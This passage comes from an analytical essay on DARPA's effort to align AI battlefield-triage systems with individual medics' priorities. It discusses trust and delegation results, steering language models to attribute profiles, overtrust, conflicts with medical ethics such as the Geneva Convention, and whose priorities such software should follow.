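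DARPA's preliminary targets for this link were intraclass correlations of 0.3 in the first phase and 0.5 in the second. Intraclass correlations are normally no higher than ordinary correlations for the same data, so the results appear to fall short of both targets.

The results for delegation look much stronger. Delegators chose the aligned system over the baseline in 85 percent of forced choices. This is compatible with a weak correlation, because someone who trusts the aligned system only slightly more will still choose it every time. Trust ratings also reflect how trusting each person is in general, which matters less when the same person compares two systems.

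However, a forced choice doesn't show that anyone would hand over the decision, because a medic who wanted neither system still had to pick one. McVay and colleagues also don't specify whether "delegators" were all the participants or only those willing to delegate. *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026), a progress report by Kitware, one of the program's contractors, describes DARPA's 85 percent target as the proportion of human decisions delegated to AI. DARPA defines it as the rate at which triage professionals prefer the aligned algorithm to the baseline, which is a much easier standard to meet.

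The evaluation team also checked whether answers to written questions predict behavior. This matters because people don't always act as they say they would. Participants triaged casualties in virtual reality, where they could move around and act more freely. McVay and colleagues report that the attribute scores predicted the order in which people treated casualties, whom they evacuated and how they tagged patients by urgency. But they don't give the sizes of these effects, so it isn't clear how well a written profile would predict an individual medic's behavior.

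A British trial used similar methods in October 2025, at barracks in Colchester and at Brize Norton. The UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) measured military participants' priorities in desktop scenarios and then in virtual reality. An AI system then played a lead medic whose priorities either matched or clashed with theirs, and they decided whether to delegate to it. They learned only afterward that the medic was an AI. This prevents opinions about AI from affecting their answers, but the trial therefore can't show whether medics would delegate to a system they know is an AI. Dstl's official account, *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield* (March 2026), gives no results.

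### Teaching a language model someone's priorities

The program's software teams also had to make an AI system adopt a given profile. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (Hu, Ray and colleagues, 2024) presents 62 triage scenarios covering six attributes, including fairness, risk aversion and "moral desert," which is close to merit focus. Cognitive scientists wrote the scenarios. Each scenario's writer labeled its options as showing a high or low level of an attribute, and at least one other researcher reviewed the labels. The labels don't show which option medics would choose.

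The researchers steered a model by describing the desired attribute level in its instructions. They sampled five answers under "high" instructions and five under "low" ones. Answers given under the instructions for the target level counted for the option they chose, and answers given under the opposite instructions counted against it. Llama 2 13B, now a very old model, chose the matching option 83 percent of the time for high targets and 86 percent for low ones. Without steering, it scored about 50 percent on each.

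*ALIGN* (Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues, 2025) shows how much instructions can matter. In one scenario, a car has injured a thief and a person who tried to stop the thief, and the thief's injuries are more serious. An unsteered model chose to treat the thief first. When told to give high priority to moral desert, the same model chose to treat the other person first because that person had more "moral merit."

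Some profiles are harder to imitate than others. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) found frequent errors in the original 62 scenarios, so for *DecisionFlow* they revised them and expanded the set to 200. With their method, GPT-4o matched high targets 90.5 percent of the time and low targets only 68 percent. Newer models may do better, but a developer should check both ends of each scale. Otherwise the system would follow some medics' priorities much less faithfully than others'.

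In *Steerable Pluralism* (Adams, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a model scores every option on every attribute, and a separate formula selects the option closest to a person's profile. Suppose a medic's profile is 0.9 for merit focus and 0.1 for affiliation focus. An option that scores 0.8 and 0.2 is 0.14 away, while one that scores 0.3 and 0.1 is 0.6 away, so the formula selects the first. Adams and colleagues tested this on moral questions and chatbot replies, not on triage. The scores are easy to inspect, and a hospital could remove forbidden options before the formula runs.

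### Is more trust a good thing?

In the Moment treats disagreement as information about the people who disagree. An answer key based on a majority vote loses that information. But a medic who underestimates internal injuries will probably trust software that makes the same mistake, and the evaluation measured trust and preference, not whether patients would have fared better.

According to DARPA's *When should machines decide?* (2024), the program aims for AI that people are willing to trust "and not be foolish to do so." An alignment score is evidence of whether people are willing to trust a system, but not of whether that trust would be foolish. *Human-Aligned AI Must Counter Overtrust* (2025) argues that people already tend to trust AI too much in grave decisions, so aligned systems should detect and counteract this. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* argues that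 rational delegation also depends on how accurate a system's beliefs are and what actions are available to it. On that view, a medic might do better to delegate to an accurate system with slightly different priorities than to one that closely shares the medic's priorities but misreads injuries.

To test whether alignment creates misplaced trust, researchers could have an aligned system and a misaligned one make the same obvious error, such as overlooking a severe hemorrhage, and see whether medics miss the aligned system's error more often.

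DARPA replies that the program concerns decisions without a clear right or wrong answer, not competence. This is a good reply for merit focus, which is largely a matter of values, but it is less convincing for search or stay. Whether a medic saves more lives by looking for other casualties depends on how many there are and how badly hurt they are. Even if nobody knows this at the time, one choice can still turn out better than the other, so software that copies a medic's habit of staying too long copies a mistake.

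Copying one expert also spreads that expert's mistakes. Suppose a hospital has five medics who each see a fifth of the patients, and one of them tends to miss internal bleeding. Only that medic's patients are at risk from the habit. If the hospital's software triages everyone by copying that medic, every patient is at risk. Copying one of the other four would avoid this, but the hospital may not know which medic has the problem.

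Some attributes may also conflict with medical ethics. Hu and colleagues define fairness as valuing no person more because of group membership, identity or prior actions. By that definition, a medic with high affiliation focus or high merit focus is unfair. The First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to determine the order in which wounded soldiers are treated, which rules out treating a comrade before a more badly injured enemy. The British trial described affiliation focus as a preference between patients with comparable injuries. Medical urgency doesn't decide between such patients, but favoring a comrade is still hard to defend to the other patient.

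Cohn and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They warn that personalization could amplify individual biases, for example by giving patients with severe disabilities lower priority, and could lead to outcomes that depart from medical standards. They say profiles should complement official doctrine and never override it. DARPA also appointed ethics and policy advisers and asked for a draft process for certifying such systems.

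The program's position on human control is less settled. In DARPA's *Developing Trustworthy AI to Inform Decisions When Every Moment Counts* (2023), Matt Turek, then the program's manager, expected that people would be able to override the software, though an override offers little protection if nobody is watching the decision. But the original call sought systems that decide without a human in the loop, and Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* describes this as the focus of the second phase, which began in April 2025 and added cybersecurity.

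### Whom should the system follow?

Following a particular person is easiest to defend when the decision is that person's to make. McVay and colleagues suggest that the method could help represent a patient's own treatment priorities. One patient may prefer a longer life and another a more active one. Software that applied the typical patient's priorities to both would serve at least one of them badly.

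The hospital commander is a harder case. Commanders are responsible for the software, which is a good reason to let them inspect its priorities and reject the software, but not to let their preferences decide which strangers are treated first. A new commander could also change the order of treatment even though nothing about the patients had changed. Commanders already cause such differences, but software would apply a commander's preferences to every case.

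The typical expert is a better guide when experts are estimating the same fact, such as a casualty's chance of survival, because averaging reduces individual errors. Following the typical expert also makes sense for an untrained soldier, who has no expert judgment of their own to copy. But majority agreement alone can't settle a question of values. If most medics favored their own unit, software that followed the majority would be unfair.

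Public rules are preferable when a decision risks harm to people who had no part in choosing the system, or when others have to predict what the system will do, as ships' officers must. Patients, courts and legislators can also challenge public rules, but they may not be able to challenge a private profile. However, rules can't cover every situation.

A system can combine these approaches. In triage, a public rule could require treating the most urgent casualty first and forbid considering blame or unit. Pooled expert estimates could determine who is most urgent. If two casualties were equally urgent and the medic could either treat one or search for more, the commander's profile could set the level of caution. The thief in the *ALIGN* example would then be treated first under every commander.
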